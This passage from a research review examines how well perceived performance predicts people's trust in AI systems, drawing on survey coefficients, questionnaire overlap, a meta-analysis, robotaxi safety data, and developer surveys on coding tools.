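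This is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust much more strongly than human likeness did for practical uses such as healthcare. One possible reason is that most people cannot check medical answers, a difficulty Zhu and Ding also mention. About one in seven respondents also hardly ever or never used generative AI, so they had little experience of its performance.

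In a third survey, *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?*, Zhao, You and colleagues (2025) asked 632 people in China to imagine a near future in which AI agents help with most of their daily life and work, and to rate those agents. They divided trust into cognitive trust, based on reasoning about what the agent can do, and emotional trust, based on feelings about it. The two predicted overall trust about equally, with coefficients of .342 and .359. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributed.

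| Factor | Kind of trust it predicted | Coefficient | Contribution to overall trust by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Cognitive | .651 | .22 |
| Pleasure | Emotional | .584 | .21 |
| Human likeness | Emotional | .325 | .12 |
| User's knowledge of AI agents | Cognitive | .240 | .08 |

Expected benefit is a stronger predictor than human likeness, but no stronger than pleasure. It is also only a rough measure of performance, since a reliable agent could still be of little use to someone. The questionnaire began by telling people that agents would soon be able to handle almost anything for them, which may have affected their answers about benefits.

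Performance was also not the strongest predictor of trust in *Supporting creative agency*, a 2026 survey about generative AI in art education. The survey reports coefficients of .262 for the influence of other people and .202 for the expectation that the tool would be useful. Students' belief that AI would help with an assignment therefore seems to have predicted their trust no better than the opinions of people around them did.

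### When two questions ask the same thing

Some of the link between perceived performance and trust comes from the wording of the questions.

| Survey | A question about performance | A question about trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Gong | "The agent is capable of consistently producing logical results." | "I believe the agent is reliable when processing my tasks." |
| Zhu and Ding | "I believe that GenAI can provide accurate health information." | "GenAI is trustworthy in terms of reliability and can provide reliable health information." |

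Respondents would find it hard to agree with one of the health questions and disagree with the other. Similar overlap is easy to find elsewhere. In *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, a study of adolescents, four of the ten questions on the trust scale are about competence. *When ease of use is not enough* defines educational AI users' trust partly as the accuracy and reliability of the system's output.

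Suppose, for example, that a trust scale averages three questions, two about willingness to depend on the system and one that repeats the person's view of its reliability. If the true correlation between willingness and perceived reliability is .30, the scale will correlate with perceived reliability at .64. Even if willingness and perceived reliability were unrelated, the scale would correlate with perceived reliability at .45.

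That is an extreme case. In Gong and Gong's data, the reliability question fits the trust scale almost as well as the other two trust questions, so people probably didn't treat it purely as a question about accuracy. We therefore can't correct the .716 by subtracting a fixed amount, but it is likely too high.

Liking a system in general can also raise people's ratings of both its reliability and their trust in it. Gong and Gong estimate that influences shared by all the questions account for 24% to 37% of the variation in each answer. If so, even unrelated questions should correlate at roughly .24 to .37. But ratings of control and reliability correlated at only .01, so the estimate is probably too high, and general liking may not explain much of the link between reliability and trust in this survey.

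It may explain more in Zhu and Ding's study. There, every pair of ratings correlated at .47 or higher, even ratings of people's skill at finding health information online and of how humanlike they found the AI. A tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire could produce the same pattern. Either would raise the figures for both human likeness and competence. The overlapping questions mainly raise the figure for competence, yet it was still no higher than the one for human likeness.

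Overlap between measures can also make users' characteristics seem more strongly related to trust than they are. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans, 521 of whom had used a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These users scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on trust in language models than the other respondents. But the trust scale includes items on activities such as spending time improving prompts, which non-users have no reason to do. Non-users averaged 7.4 on a scale that starts at 6.

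Personality made much less difference. Among users, trust had rank correlations of .10 to .16 with extraversion and openness to experience, equivalent to ordinary correlations of roughly .16 to .25. De Duro and colleagues also wrote a question on whether language models work "with competence and precision, without hallucinations", but dropped it because it added little to the other trust questions. This is another sign that people do not sharply separate trust from perceived ability.

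The best-known trust scale has a similar problem. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000, after asking people how closely various words were related to trust. Razin and Feigh (2023) point out in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* that the final questions came from the groups of words for trust between people. Those groups put "reliability" with "honesty", "friendship" and "love", and the scale represents all of these words with the statement that the system is reliable. People who read that statement about an alarm are more likely to think of its error rate than of honesty or friendship. Researchers often use the scale to measure trust in a machine's capability, even though its designers left out words such as "competence".

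### Pooling the questionnaires

Razin and Feigh also pooled 15 questionnaire studies that measured several beliefs about a machine and tested how these beliefs predicted trust. They used partial correlations, which measure the link between two ratings after controlling for the other ratings in the same analysis. Partial correlations test the ranking better than separate correlations do, although the studies did not all control for the same variables.

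| Belief or reaction | Sources | Partial correlation with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine understands the user's goals and ways of working | 7 | .52 | .47 to .57 |
| It is capable and reliable | 7 | .47 | .26 to .67 |
| It keeps to rules and norms | 5 | .40 | .34 to .46 |
| It supports the user's goals | 8 | .37 | .17 to .57 |
| It seems warm, likeable or comfortable to use | 1 | .36 | .29 to .43 |
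| Technology in general is trustworthy | 3 | .30 | .19 to .41 |

The figures of .52 and .30 include a correction for studies that may be missing from the literature. Without it, the .52 would be .47, the same as for capability. Capability is near the top, but its lead over keeping to rules is only .07 (interval about −.14 to .28). Razin and Feigh conclude that focusing on capability alone "may be a mistake".

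Capability stood out more clearly as a predictor of whether people intended to use the machine. Its partial correlation with intention was .33, compared with .12 for keeping to rules, though the .12 figure comes from a single study. People may want a machine to behave properly before they call it trustworthy, but decide whether to use it mainly based on whether it works. However, intentions are only questionnaire answers, and some of the capability questions are about how useful the machine is, which is close to whether people want to use it.

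The same review offers some evidence that performance matters more as users gain experience. It cites work by Merritt and Ilgen in which the effects of general attitudes and first impressions weakened with use, while capability became more important. In another study by Merritt, people's liking for a system could account entirely for their early use of it. A survey that mixes new and experienced users will average over this change.

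### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis allow a comparison between trust and a measured safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, a US robotaxi company, had analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver and found that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If trust closely followed measured performance, most people should prefer a Waymo to an ordinary taxi.

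Surveys suggest that many people do not trust driverless cars. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Most doubted the safety of driverless taxis, and only 5% had recently used one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Texans were more favourable, but they wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary's *Poll* (2026).

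Riders can learn very little about safety from their own trips, so this gap does not show that people are indifferent to performance. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash every 300,000 miles. A driverless car with 82% fewer crashes would have one about every 1.7 million miles. A passenger who travels 1,000 miles a year would have a 0.3% chance of being in such a crash that year with human drivers and a 0.06% chance with driverless cars. More than 99% of passengers in both groups would see no such crash, so riding feels equally safe. In the laboratory, by contrast, people can often see a system's errors within a few dozen trials.

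People therefore have to judge safety from news, reputation and the company's own figures, which they may not know or believe. News reports concentrate on failures, and one bad failure can damage trust more than many small ones. Razin and Feigh describe air traffic control research in which a single accident harmed trust more than frequent false alarms did. A self-driving car with a better average record than human drivers could still lose trust if its rare crashes receive more attention than theirs.

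Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses. A better safety record would not reduce that fear, but safety may still explain some of the discomfort with the cars. Most Londoners in YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* were uncomfortable with them. Londoners tended to believe that self-driving cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers, but many may have thought they were not yet that safe.

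Changes in trust over time are also hard to interpret, because whether trust appears to be rising or falling depends on which question the researcher asks. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* shows that US public opinion of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more people said they would consider using it. Someone might dislike the company and still be willing to ride in its cars. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, likewise describes Americans as becoming more open to self-driving cars but not ready to give up driving completely.

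### Coding tools and military robots

Software developers get much more feedback than taxi passengers, because faulty code often fails as soon as they run it. Even so, their trust has not always risen as AI tools improved. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. The share who used or planned to use them also rose, from 76% to 84%.

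One explanation is that people see more mistakes when they use a tool more. A developer who gives a tool ten tasks a day will see about one failure a day if it succeeds 90% of the time. If the tool improves to 95% and the developer gives it 50 tasks a day, there will be two or three. Developers may also assign harder tasks as the tools get better, so the error rate they see could stay the same or rise. The change in distrust could also come from differences in who answered the survey each year.

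Gong and Gong's less technical users also had mixed opinions, giving their agents an average of 3.6 on a seven-point scale for accuracy and consistency but 4.2 for trust. The two sets of questions may not be equally easy to agree with, so we can't conclude much from the difference. But people could reasonably depend on a tool they consider error-prone if they can check its work or use it only for easy jobs.

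The two military robots that Hancock and colleagues mention seem to fit the claim about performance better, since Sgt. Talon won honours for its work and the armed SWORD went unused after malfunctions. But these are anecdotes, and nobody measured trust in either robot. The Purple Heart is for soldiers wounded or killed in action, so giving one to a robot may show affection as much as trust. The stakes also differed, because an armed robot that moves unexpectedly could kill the soldiers beside it.

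SWORD also illustrates a problem with surveys of current users, which leave out everyone who has given up on a system. Suppose 100 people try a coding tool. It works well for 60, whose trust averages 70 out of 100, and badly for the other 40, whose trust averages 30. The 30 least trusting of those 40, who average 20, stop using it, while the ten who stay average 60. A survey of everyone who tried the tool would show a 40-point gap in trust between people with good and bad experiences, but a survey of current users would show a gap of only 10 points.

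Surveys can therefore understate or exaggerate the effect of performance. Recording a system's errors together with its users' trust would help to separate the two problems, but few studies do this. Companies that make coding tools are well placed to do so. They could record how often each developer's AI-written code fails its tests and ask the same developers about trust every few weeks, including those who have stopped using the tool.
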